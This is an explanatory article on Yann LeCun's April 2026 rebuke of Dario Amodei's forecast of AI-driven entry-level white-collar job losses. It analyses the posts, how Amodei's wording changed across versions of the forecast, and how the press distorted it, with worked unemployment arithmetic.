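# Yann LeCun's April 2026 rebuke of Dario Amodei's forecast of mass white-collar job losses

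## What LeCun said, and what he was answering

In April 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic. Amodei had warned since May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. LeCun wrote on the social network X that Amodei was wrong and knew nothing about how technology changes the labor market, and he told readers to listen to economists instead. Their dispute continues an old argument in economics about whether machines that do people's work leave those people unemployed.

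### The two men

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network method behind today's AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, and by April 2026 he was a professor at New York University and executive chairman of a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. According to *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...* (Oreskovic, 2026), AMI Labs had just raised $1.03 billion on the bet that large language models, the text-trained systems that Anthropic and its rivals sell, are the wrong route to human-level reasoning.

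Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models and sells them largely to businesses and programmers. The company presents itself as the cautious AI lab, and in April 2026 it was holding back a new model, Mythos, because it could help hackers. LeCun's comment on that decision was "BS from self-delusion", as Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* (2026) reported. His posts about jobs therefore came during a wider quarrel.

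Each man had a commercial reason for his view. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells language models, and a model that can do a junior analyst's work is worth a lot of money. Investors in LeCun's company, AMI Labs, stand to gain if such models stop improving. These interests are a reason to check both men's claims, but they don't show which of them is right.

### An old clip

LeCun was reacting to a video clip of Amodei that was recirculating on X. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, the fullest record of the posts, traces Amodei's remarks to a Fox News interview. Fox News lists the interview under 29 May, and neighboring items about Andrew Cuomo's run for mayor of New York indicate that the year was 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had first published the forecast one day earlier.

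The clip LeCun was answering seems more likely to have come from Amodei's Fox interview than from CBS News, though the dates don't quite fit. One X user objected that the clip was six months old, but by 18 April 2026 the Fox interview was nearly eleven months old. Amodei had repeated the forecast to CBS News in November 2025, which is closer to six months, so the clip may have come from there, or the user may have guessed. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* retold the Fox interview as news on 20 April 2026, and Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* did the same in May, which suggests that the old footage was circulating that spring.

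The clip's origin matters a little because the wording varied. In the long passages of the Fox interview that Open Magazine quotes, Amodei expresses worry, says the future is hard to predict, and gives no 50% figure. It is unclear whether LeCun was answering those words or another user's blunter caption for them.

### The posts, one by one

LeCun began his first post, on 18 April, with "Dario is wrong" and wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". He told readers, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", and referred them instead to economists "who have spent their career studying this". Sam is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Yoshua and Geoff are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

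The words "on this topic" limit the advice. LeCun was not telling people to ignore AI researchers about AI.

Told that the clip was old, LeCun replied, "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." Business Today had published the reply by early afternoon on 19 April, Indian time, so it came within a day or so of the first post. The words "destructive" and "dangerous" added a charge of harm that the first post had not made, but LeCun did not say in the reply who would be hurt or how.

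MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes other replies from the same thread but doesn't date them. One user argued that AI differs from earlier technology because it can replace human agency. LeCun answered that technical progress had always made people more productive and displaced some professions, "yet this has never caused long-term mass unemployment". He added that people like Amodei wrongly present AI as qualitatively different from earlier revolutions. He called AI "a good scapegoat" for the large layoffs that companies were then announcing, and thought uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. He also disputed the lesson of a famous bad prediction by the economist Paul Krugman, and compared a tech chief executive's grasp of labor economics with a Formula 1 boss's grasp of thermodynamics.

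On 20 April, shortly after noon, LeCun (2026) replied to another X user, Rohan Paul, this time about Hinton. "I love Geoff," he wrote, but Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about technological revolutions and the labor market. He went on: "Again, don't listen to AI scientists, as brilliant as they might be". AI chief executives deserved even less of a hearing on questions of labor economics. For those, people should go to reputable economists, and he listed five accounts:

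- Philippe Aghion, who studies innovation and growth and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics
- Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 prize
- Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who studies how firms use digital technology
- Andrew McAfee of MIT, Brynjolfsson's co-author on several books
- David Autor of MIT, a labor economist known for work on how computers change the tasks in a job

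The first post probably named at least some of them too. Business Today's quotation from it includes no names, but Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun's Labor Market Warning* (2026), which dates the post to 18 April, reports that LeCun recommended Aghion and Brynjolfsson there. That article also wrongly describes him as still employed by Meta, so it is not fully reliable. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives all five names alongside the first post's phrase about economists' careers, and LeCun's use of "Again" on 20 April is consistent with his having given a similar list before. The line about Hinton knowing less than Amodei appears only in the 20 April post.

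Press summaries tend to combine LeCun's posts into a single statement. The Logic, for instance, reported that he wanted people to heed economists like Acemoglu over AI researchers like Amodei and Hinton, which could describe what he wrote on either day. When "wrong", "destructive" and "even less than Dario" appear in one paragraph, they come from three posts answering different people.

In his 20 April post, LeCun rated Hinton's understanding below Amodei's, yet told people to listen to chief executives even less than to scientists. If only knowledge mattered, the order would be reversed. He gave another reason in May, in an Axios interview summarized by Fortune (2026), when he said chief executives have a "vested interest" in making their own products seem powerful. He therefore had two complaints about Amodei as a source, ignorance and vested interest, and only the first applies to Hinton,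 who has no AI company to promote. Both arguably apply to LeCun himself as executive chairman of AMI Labs, and he did include himself among the people to ignore.

### Before and after April

The two men had clashed over the same forecast in June 2025. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim* reported that LeCun, after a week of criticizing Amodei, echoed the objections of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", but he was talking about Amodei's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI, not about jobs.

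No direct reply to LeCun from Amodei or Anthropic has turned up, and neither Business Today nor MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports one. In early May, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described Amodei as "changing the narrative" on white-collar work, but that does not amount to a reply to LeCun.

Amodei came closest to answering LeCun in June 2026, when he spoke to Bloomberg about critics who call his warnings a marketing stunt. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) names Huang among those critics but not LeCun. Amodei said that he discusses remedies, such as tax policy, in every interview, and that he had spent five pages of an essay on the difference between tasks and jobs. He blamed social media for cutting interviews into three-second clips, and LeCun's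 posts began with roughly that kind of clip. Amodei said that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming", and that he was "still of the same order of concern". He addressed the accusation of salesmanship but not LeCun's point about the history of technology.

### The terms of the dispute

An *entry-level white-collar job* is a first or junior post in office or professional work, such as a first-year lawyer, analyst, consultant or programmer. *Displacement* means that people lose tasks or jobs because a machine now does them. It can happen without dismissals, as when a law firm hires ten trainees a year instead of twenty because software now reads the documents.

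The *unemployment rate* is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force is everyone working or looking for work, so people who stop looking drop out of both the unemployed count and the labor force. The rate by itself is therefore a poor gauge of displacement. Suppose a country has 100 people in its labor force, 96 working and 4 looking, so unemployment is 4%. Ten of the 96 hold entry-level white-collar jobs, and AI eliminates five of those jobs.

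| What the five people do next | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All look for work and find none | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| All find other work | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| All stop looking | 4 | 95 | about 4.2% |

In every row of the table, half of entry-level white-collar jobs have gone. Amodei's forecast, as Axios published it, predicts both this loss and a rise in unemployment to 10–20%. The table shows why the two should be treated separately. The jobs could disappear without that rise in unemployment if people move to other work quickly enough. Unemployment could also reach 10% in an ordinary deep recession, with AI playing no part.

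LeCun's phrase, *long-term mass unemployment*, describes an even more severe outcome, in which joblessness is high across the whole economy for years. He accepts that technology shifts some jobs temporarily and eliminates some professions. So a decade of high unemployment among junior lawyers alone would not contradict his statement.

*AI exposure* is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or is already being used to do. It is easy to misread as a count of lost jobs. The Miami Herald article cites an MIT study which found that AI can already perform the work of 11.7% of the US labor market, but its closing summary describes this as the share that AI "can already replace". The figure measures what AI can do. Job losses also depend on whether firms buy the technology, whether it is cheaper than staff after including the cost of checking its output, and whether demand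 for the work grows when its price falls.

### What LeCun was claiming

LeCun's posts contain four claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

The plain meaning of "Dario is wrong" is that the forecast is false. LeCun did not say which part he meant, and his later remarks mostly address mass unemployment and hardly touch on junior office jobs. On a strict reading, both men could turn out to be right about what each cares about most, since half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without lasting mass unemployment.

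**Past technological revolutions did not cause lasting mass unemployment, and AI is one more of them.** This is LeCun's reason for calling the forecast false. He repeated the second claim in May to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), saying there is "nothing qualitatively different" about this revolution, only another set of tools that makes people more efficient. Amodei could accept the history and still deny that it applies to AI, since he describes AI as a substitute for human labor in general. LeCun has also long held that language models cannot reach human-level reasoning, a subject on which he is an expert. That would be a technical reason to doubt that they will replace half of all junior staff, but, curiously, he left it out of the April posts and relied on economic history instead.

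**AI leaders are the wrong people to ask.** This claim weakens LeCun's other claim, that the forecast is false. If nobody should listen to him about jobs, his word that Amodei is wrong about them shouldn't count either. He is best read as reporting what he takes economists to think. His verdict is then as reliable as his reading of Aghion, Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Autor, and it depends on those five roughly agreeing with each other and with him. Another difficulty is that a forecast about AI and jobs depends partly on how capable AI will be in five years, which is not a question in labor economics.

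**LeCun says the forecast does harm.** He called it "destructive" and "dangerous" in April and, according to Fortune, called such talk "extremely destructive" in May. The harm depends on how people respond to the forecast, and even an accurate forecast can cause damage before it comes true, so employment figures and the history of the power loom can't settle this claim. Settling it would take evidence of what people did after hearing the warning, such as whether students changed their degrees or whether firms stopped hiring juniors sooner than the software justified.

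## What Amodei's forecast claims

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Amodei gave several versions of the forecast that LeCun called wrong, changing the verb, his stated confidence and the emphasis. In May 2026 he seemed to some reporters to back away from it. The figure of half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years comes from the first version, and he repeated it in January 2026.

### The first version, May 2025

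Axios published the forecast on 28 May 2025, after an interview in Amodei's San Francisco office. It reported that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The reporters attributed this forecast to Amodei but used their own words rather than quoting him. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the government balances its budget and annual economic growth reaches 10%, but "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant unemployment, although the phrase literally includes retirees and students.

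Axios also described how "Amodei and others" feared the losses would happen. AI companies keep improving their models, while the government keeps quiet and most workers pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders notice how much they could save. They stop opening new jobs and refilling the ones people leave, then replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. If this account is right, hiring should fall before dismissals rise. Amodei thought the move from AI that helps with a job to AI that does it could take "a couple of years or less".

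Amodei was vaguer in television interviews the next day. In the Fox News interview, as Open Magazine quotes it, he worried that AI would first augment junior office work and "before long" replace it, so that the pipeline into such work would "contract and dry up". On timing, he said only that it wouldn't surprise him if "big effects" began to show within one to five years. This is a much weaker claim than the one in Axios, since a drop of a fifth in junior hiring in 2029 would arguably satisfy it.

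According to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, Amodei told CNN on the same day that he had no exact timeline. As evidence of the trend, he said that people were then using AI to help them with work 60% of the time and to do the work outright 40% of the time, and that the gap was closing. Those figures describe how people use AI and don't measure job losses.

### From "could" to "will disrupt"

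In September 2025, at an Axios event in Washington, Amodei called it "likely" that AI would take over jobs, as Shibu (2025) reported in *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*. In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the effect on jobs would be "faster than what we've seen with previous technology", a remark that Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* quoted in its headline. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes the remark at greater length, and the sentence before it begins "Without intervention". At a *New York Times* conference in December, he argued that the market could not solve the problem alone and that governments should prepare to retrain workers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* (2025).

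If governments act and the job losses don't come, Amodei can fairly say that he was forecasting what would happen without government action.

His fullest statement came on 26 January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the main text, Amodei put the half-of-jobs figure under his own name, writing that he had predicted AI "could displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In a footnote, which Axios quoted, he kept the same share of jobs and the same one to five years, but wrote that AI "will disrupt" them. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is softer than "displace" and much softer than "wipe out", because a job that changes beyond recognition has arguably been disrupted even if the same person keeps doing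 it.

In the essay, Amodei also wrote that he expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years. He set the window for job losses at one to five years because of *diffusion lag*, the time between a technology becoming capable of something and firms using it widely. He complained that some critics had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present, and he agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. He therefore also expected low unemployment in early 2026.

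Amodei wrote that in the longer run he would bet "pretty strongly against" AI following the usual course, in which workers move to new jobs and full employment returns. His reason was that AI is a *general labor substitute*, meaning that it replaces human work in general and not just one trade or skill. His chapter on the economy leaves out the forecast of 10–20% unemployment, and the only "10–20%" in it is a rate of economic growth.

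### A softer May and a harder June

On 5 May 2026 Amodei sounded more optimistic when he shared a stage in Manhattan with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg read this as a turn to the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises demand so much that total use of the input grows. Amodei also said in the same exchange that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption".

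Amodei's position changed less than it seemed to. In his January essay, he had already described people doing ten times more of the remaining 10%, referring to farming when machines did most of the work but not all of it. He went on to say that machines later did nearly everything and farm jobs collapsed. The remark is also consistent with his forecast. If each junior lawyer gets through ten times as much work, the number of junior lawyers holds steady only if clients want ten times as much. If clients want five times as much, half the jobs disappear.

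In June, Amodei returned to the darker outlook, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*, called this a re-escalation. It was one compared with May, but it seems, if anything, milder than his January position, since "a decent possibility" is weaker than a strong bet and the passage on jobs gives no percentage or date. Amodei also told ABC News that employment had always recovered after past innovations but that people might need help this time, as Leath (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He therefore seems to accept most of LeCun's account of history but reject the conclusion LeCun draws from it.

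In August, Amodei defended himself in a long post on X. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he denied having been too negative, again blamed social media clips, and pointed to essays that give equal room to risks and benefits. It gives no new figure for jobs.

### What he wants done about it

Amodei has attached remedies to the forecast from the start. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax" to Axios, under which perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. That looks far too hopeful, at least as an annual sum, because raising $1 trillion from a 3% tax would take about $33 trillion of revenue. In the January essay Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application companies together taking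 in about $3 trillion a year, and 3% of that is $90 billion. If a fifth of the US labor force, about 34 million people, were out of work and shared that money, each would get less than $3,000 a year.

Amodei later proposed broader taxes, calling in the January essay for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warned other billionaires that if they did not back a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also wanted firms to use AI to do more with the same staff, and to reassign people before laying them off.

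The June essay has the most detailed list of policy proposals. Amodei asked first for better government statistics on displacement. To slow job losses, he proposed retention tax incentives, training grants and *wage insurance*, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He would add a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Some accounts omit that condition and say he simply called for a basic income.

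Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay, with responses that depend on the unemployment rate:

- At around 5%, it wants capital accounts that give every American a stake in AI-driven growth, along with wage insurance and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI.
- At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay for basic needs once benefits run out. It would also support government rules on the pace of displacement, provided that they bind every firm.
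- Above historical peaks, it expects a large share of the workforce to need long-term income support. It lists basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use as candidates, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

Anthropic acknowledges that American evidence on wage insurance is encouraging but that studies from Canada and Germany are less so. It also acknowledges that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more tightly to having a job. The company put up $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship program, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*.

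### What "half of jobs" could mean

Amodei and his interviewers have used "wipe out", "displace", "replace" and "disrupt" for what sounds like one event, but the words could describe at least three different events.

Firms might dismiss half of their junior staff. This is probably what most people picture, and it would be easy to see, because layoffs would surge while junior headcount fell in payroll records. If layoffs stay near their usual level until May 2030, this version of the forecast is false, regardless of what happens to hiring.

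Firms might instead leave posts unfilled. Suppose each trainee stays for two years at the law firm that cuts its intake from twenty trainees a year to ten. The firm goes from forty trainees to thirty after one year and twenty after two, losing half the jobs without dismissing anyone. This version fits the mechanism in Axios and the "pipeline" in the Fox interview better than mass dismissal does. It would not appear in layoff counts, so the data to watch are vacancies, new hires and the number of people in their early twenties working in these occupations.

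The forecast could also mean that AI will take over half the tasks in junior jobs while people keep the jobs. Usage data would be the evidence for this, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks what people in different occupations do with Claude, though one company's logs don't represent the whole economy. Read this way, the forecast could come true well before 2030 without any job losses. That makes it nearly impossible to refute but also not very alarming, so LeCun would have little reason to object to it.

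The fairest test of the forecast is probably the number of people in junior office jobs, regardless of how that number falls, because the first version used the phrase "wipe out" and paired the loss with a jump in unemployment. If the forecast is right, the number should fall to roughly half its May 2025 level by May 2030, with the losses concentrated in the occupations where firms use AI most. A drop of 10 or 15% would support the direction Amodei predicted but would be strong evidence against the size he predicted.

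Five years from the forecast's first publication is May 2030. Amodei wrote "1–5 years" again in January 2026, so a generous reader could extend the deadline to January 2031. But he presented it as the prediction he had made in 2025, so May 2030 seems right. The one-year mark has already passed. According to Huamani, the latest US unemployment rate in early June 2026 was 4.3%, which rules out only the fastest version of the forecast.

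The word "could" is a harder problem. None of these versions gives a numerical probability, so if junior employment is thriving in 2030, Amodei will not strictly have said anything false. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a forecast in July 2026 that is easier to test. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote in an essay that Lichtenberg reported, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg saw a sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. The two forecasts can both be right, but only if unemployment goes from near its present level to 10% or more in the less than three years between July 2027 and May 2030.

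If unemployment reaches 10%, economic output should help show whether AI or a recession caused it. Output falls in a recession, whereas in Amodei's scenario the economy grows very fast while many people are out of work. Anthropic also suggests watching wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse.

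### Whether halving junior jobs could produce 10–20% unemployment

In March 2026 the United States had 7.2 million unemployed people, 4.3% of a labor force of about 168 million, and about 161 million people had jobs. In a labor force that size, 10–20% unemployment would mean about 17–34 million people looking for work.

Whether losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs could do this depends on how many such jobs there are. Axios gave no number or definition. Official US statistics break employment down by occupation and by age, but have no category for entry-level white-collar work. The table therefore works backwards to show how big that category would have to be. It assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work without finding any, and that nobody else's job changes.

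| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase since March 2026 | Entry-level white-collar jobs needed at the start | Share of all US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8 million | 9.6 million | 19.2 million | 12% |
| 20% | 33.6 million | 26.4 million | 52.8 million | 33% |

If white-collar work, counted broadly to include sales and clerical jobs, makes up about 60% of employment, or about 96 million jobs, then one in five of those jobs would have to be entry-level for unemployment to reach 10%, which is possible on a loose definition. For unemployment to reach 20%, more than half would have to be entry-level, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of the term.

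The table also overstates the rise in unemployment, because some people who lost their jobs would find other work. If a third of them did, the category would need to contain nearly 29 million jobs for unemployment to reach 10%. Under a narrower definition that counts 10 million entry-level white-collar jobs, losing half of them would raise unemployment to about 7.3%, even if nobody found other work.

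So the halving alone could just about produce the bottom of Amodei's range, but could not plausibly produce the top. Unemployment would reach 20% only if AI also took the jobs of many experienced workers, or if the first losses caused others, for instance because people without wages spend less. Axios, not quoting Amodei, wrote of "tens of millions of jobs" going in a very short time, which is about the scale required.

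The qualifier "entry-level" greatly reduces the number of jobs the forecast covers. Ma left it out and described the forecast as a loss of 50% of white-collar jobs. On the same assumptions, that would mean about 48 million jobs lost and an unemployment rate of around 33%, well above anything in the forecast that Axios published.

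## How April 2026 coverage restated the forecast

In the second half of April 2026, several outlets printed versions of Amodei's forecast that differed from the original. Some were reporting on LeCun's posts, and others presented Amodei's May 2025 Fox interview as recent. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs became half of all tech jobs, and "could" became "will". These are different forecasts, so evidence against one may not count against another.

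The coverage was uneven. Nairametrics (2026), a Nigerian business site, quoted the Fox interview at length but did not mention the 50% figure. Telecom Live's *Why Yann LeCun says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei knows nothing* summarized the dispute in two paragraphs. MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026) is a one-sentence notice about a Business Insider article that quoted Acemoglu. The Miami Herald article came from the financial site TheStreet and does not mention LeCun.

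The table compares the wording of April 2026 coverage with Amodei's forecast in Axios that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years.

| Outlet | Date | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | 19 April | "could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs" | Tech jobs at every level replace junior office jobs in every industry |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Undated | "50% of all tech jobs… will be completely wiped out" | The same change of jobs, and "could" becomes "will" |
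| Miami Herald | 20 April | "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems" | Amodei's "I worry" disappears |
| Nairametrics | 20 April | "would take over a large number of entry-level white-collar jobs" | "A large number" replaces half, and "would" replaces "could" |
| MIT | 22 April | "50% of entry level office jobs will be eliminated" | "Could" becomes "will" |
| Telecom Live | Undated | "could eliminate several entry-level white-collar jobs" | "Several" replaces half |

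### Half of which jobs

Business Today gave two versions of the forecast in one article. It first described the forecast as the loss of half of all tech jobs, then reported further down that AI could wipe out "nearly 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs", which is close to what Amodei originally said.

"All tech jobs" includes senior jobs, which the original forecast did not, but leaves out entry-level white-collar jobs outside tech. Suppose a software company employs 100 programmers and an accounting firm employs 100 accountants, with 20 juniors at each. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear, each firm loses 10 people. If half of all tech jobs disappear, the software company loses 50 and the accounting firm loses none.

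Amodei's forecast can also come true at a company where the forecast about tech jobs fails badly. This would happen if the software company dropped 10 juniors and hired 15 experienced engineers to supervise the AI, leaving it with 105 programmers. Strong hiring of senior engineers would therefore be good evidence against the version in Business Today's opening but almost no evidence against the one in Axios.

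By dropping the words "entry-level", the coverage also loses one of the main reasons for concern. The Miami Herald article quotes Emily Galvin-Almanza, an attorney who runs the nonprofit Partners for Justice, as saying that firms that stop hiring juniors "won't have experienced people 5 or 10 years later". Her objection is about the loss of junior jobs, and it has much less force against a forecast in which jobs disappear at every level.

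Business Today made a subtler change when it wrote that Amodei had cautioned about "mass layoffs". Axios had written of the "possible mass elimination of jobs" and described a process that began with firms leaving posts empty. Someone who took the warning to be about layoffs would look for evidence in layoff figures, which don't count unfilled posts.

### Where the "all tech jobs" line came from

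MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East has the most extreme wording. It quotes Amodei as saying in his Fox interview that "50% of all tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would be wiped out. The prediction is unclear because the 50% might apply to every group in the list or only to tech jobs, and "entry-level" might describe all three professions or only the lawyers.

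Amodei probably did not say, at least on Fox, that half of all tech jobs "will be completely wiped out." Nairametrics and Open Magazine both quote his answer about junior jobs at length, and neither includes that line. It is also missing from the passage in Punjab Kesari's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of “serious employment crisis”*, though that passage matches Open Magazine's text so closely that the two shouldn't count as independent sources. TheStreet quoted the Fox interview too, but took its 50% figure from Axios. The line would have been the best quotation in any of these reports, so it would be odd for all of them to omit it.

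The order of the professions also suggests that the disputed line did not come from the interview. In the passage that Open Magazine quotes, Amodei lists finance, consulting and tech, and does not mention law. Axios lists technology, finance, law and consulting. The disputed line lists tech, law, consulting and finance. Telecom Live uses the same order in describing what Amodei said on television, and so does Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), which the telecoms trade publication ran on 6 May. These outlets may all have taken the list, directly or through one another, from a single text circulating with the clip.

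The wording most likely came from a caption by whoever reposted the clip on X. Like many captions, it puts a number, four professions and a time range into one sentence, and it mixes up jobs with the people who do them. Business Today's opening also used "all tech jobs" within about a day of LeCun's first post, which would make sense if reporters could see the phrase next to his words.

It is still unclear, though, whether Amodei spoke the line. The press quoted only parts of the interview, and Fox News gives only a one-line description of it, with no transcript. The full recording would show whether he said it, and the post LeCun was answering would show whether someone else wrote the line.

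If LeCun was answering a caption like this one, "Dario is wrong" referred to a claim Amodei may never have made. That would also explain a mismatch in the coverage. LeCun replied that technology does not cause long-term mass unemployment, but the disputed line gives no unemployment figure, and neither Business Today nor MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions Amodei's 10–20%. Half of all tech jobs could disappear without mass unemployment across the economy. LeCun's argument from history fits the Axios version much better, and he had been criticizing Amodei's job forecasts since June 2025, so he may well have had the full forecast in mind.

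### "Could" and "will"

TheStreet's "will" came from shortening a quotation. According to Open Magazine, Amodei named several kinds of entry-level work in the Fox interview and said he worried that they were "going to be first augmented, but before long replaced by AI systems". TheStreet printed this as "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems", in quotation marks. The shorter version omits his worry and the stage in which AI helps junior staff before replacing them. The change of verb matters less, since "going to be" is about as definite as "will". TheStreet also wrote that Amodei "did not speak in vague terms", although his next words in the fuller quotation are "It's hard to predict the future".

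TheStreet restated the 50% figure more carefully. It wrote that AI "could" eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, kept "entry-level" and the unemployment range, and credited Axios. It shortened "one to five years" to "within five years" in that sentence, but the full range appears later in the article.

Coverage had begun to present the forecast as more certain well before April. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that, according to Amodei's essay, half of these jobs "will be eliminated" within one to five years. Amodei is partly to blame, because a footnote in the essay used "will", though with the softer verb "disrupt". In May 2025, CNN (2025) had kept "could" but exaggerated the share of jobs from half to all, when it titled its video of Amodei with the claim that AI "could wipe out all white collar entry level jobs".

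Replacing "could" with "will" makes the forecast much easier to reject. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing half of junior office jobs by 2030 can agree that it could happen but must deny that it will. LeCun is probably right to call the "will" version wrong, since there are many ways so large and specific a loss might not happen. To reject the "could" version, he would have to show that the loss is close to impossible. In the posts the press quoted, he makes a claim that strong only about mass unemployment.

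Nairametrics kept most of Amodei's hedges in its quotations, although its web address refers to AI replacing "most" entry-level jobs. It also printed a sentence that Open Magazine's account lacks: "I do think that this is something we can prevent." Amodei then says that nobody can stop "the AI bus", so "this" presumably means the employment crisis, not AI itself. If the transcription is right, Amodei was describing an avoidable outcome, and "will be replaced" misstates him badly. But the transcriber may have misheard "don't" as "do", which would reverse the meaning, and the next sentence does begin with "I don't think".

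### The age of the clip

Telecom Live called the source "a recent TV interview". Business Today more accurately used "earlier" and "older", but gave no year. Nairametrics and TheStreet did not date the Fox interview either. The only remarks by Amodei that TheStreet dated were from Davos in January 2026, so a reader could easily have concluded that the Fox interview came after Davos.

The evidence that the Fox News interview dates from 2025 is fairly strong. Transformer's *AI unemployment discourse is heating up* describes a Fox News appearance by Amodei "soon after" his Axios interview, which appeared on 28 May 2025. His estimate of the technology also fits that date. He told Fox that AI was "probably at the level of a smart college student", up from a smart high school student two years before. By January 2026 he was writing that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably arrive in much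 less than five years, so "smart college student" would have been an oddly modest description of the models of April 2026. Anyone who thought the interview was new would have assumed he was describing those models.

Dating the forecast to April 2026 instead of May 2025 also moves the end of its five years from May 2030 to April 2031. The date mattered more for judging the dispute that spring, because readers could check a forecast from May 2025 against nearly a year of employment data, but not one that Amodei had just made.

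TheStreet also confused the two interviews by attributing to Fox News a remark that Axios had published: "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen." In Axios, the remark immediately follows a sentence about workers who won't realize the risk until it hits them. In TheStreet's introduction, Amodei warns that most people "in government and business" are not ready. He also complained about lawmakers to both Axios and Fox, so this does not distort his general view, but readers may not find the quotation in the Fox footage.

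### Figures that the outlets added

Neither Business Today nor MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East tested the forecast against employment data, but TheStreet tried to. Under a heading about hiring data that "already show AI effects", it cited a SignalFire report that new-graduate hiring at the largest tech companies had fallen nearly 50% from pre-pandemic levels. It then cited an October 2025 report by Yale University's Budget Lab that found no widespread job losses from AI.

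The SignalFire figure is easy to misread because TheStreet's list of key figures puts "nearly 50%" a few lines below Amodei's "up to 50%". SignalFire's figure is about hiring at a handful of companies, while Amodei's is about jobs across all office work. SignalFire also compares hiring with pre-pandemic levels, so its figure includes any decline before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which AI can't explain.

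Nairametrics cited an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI potentially affects 25% of jobs worldwide and 34% in high-income countries, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would influence nearly 40% of jobs globally. It said Amodei's warning "confirms" that these bodies' concerns about job losses are "not unfounded", but one person's forecast cannot confirm another's. The percentages measure exposure to AI, and a job can be heavily exposed without disappearing.

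Capacity's May article added the most data in support of LeCun's argument, including the US unemployment rate of 4.3% in March 2026 and findings from Anthropic's own tracking of the labor market. Capacity presents these figures as its own context, though they follow a summary of LeCun's views and could be mistaken for his. The April posts quoted by Business Today and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East contain no employment statistics. In them, LeCun argues from history and the authority of economists.

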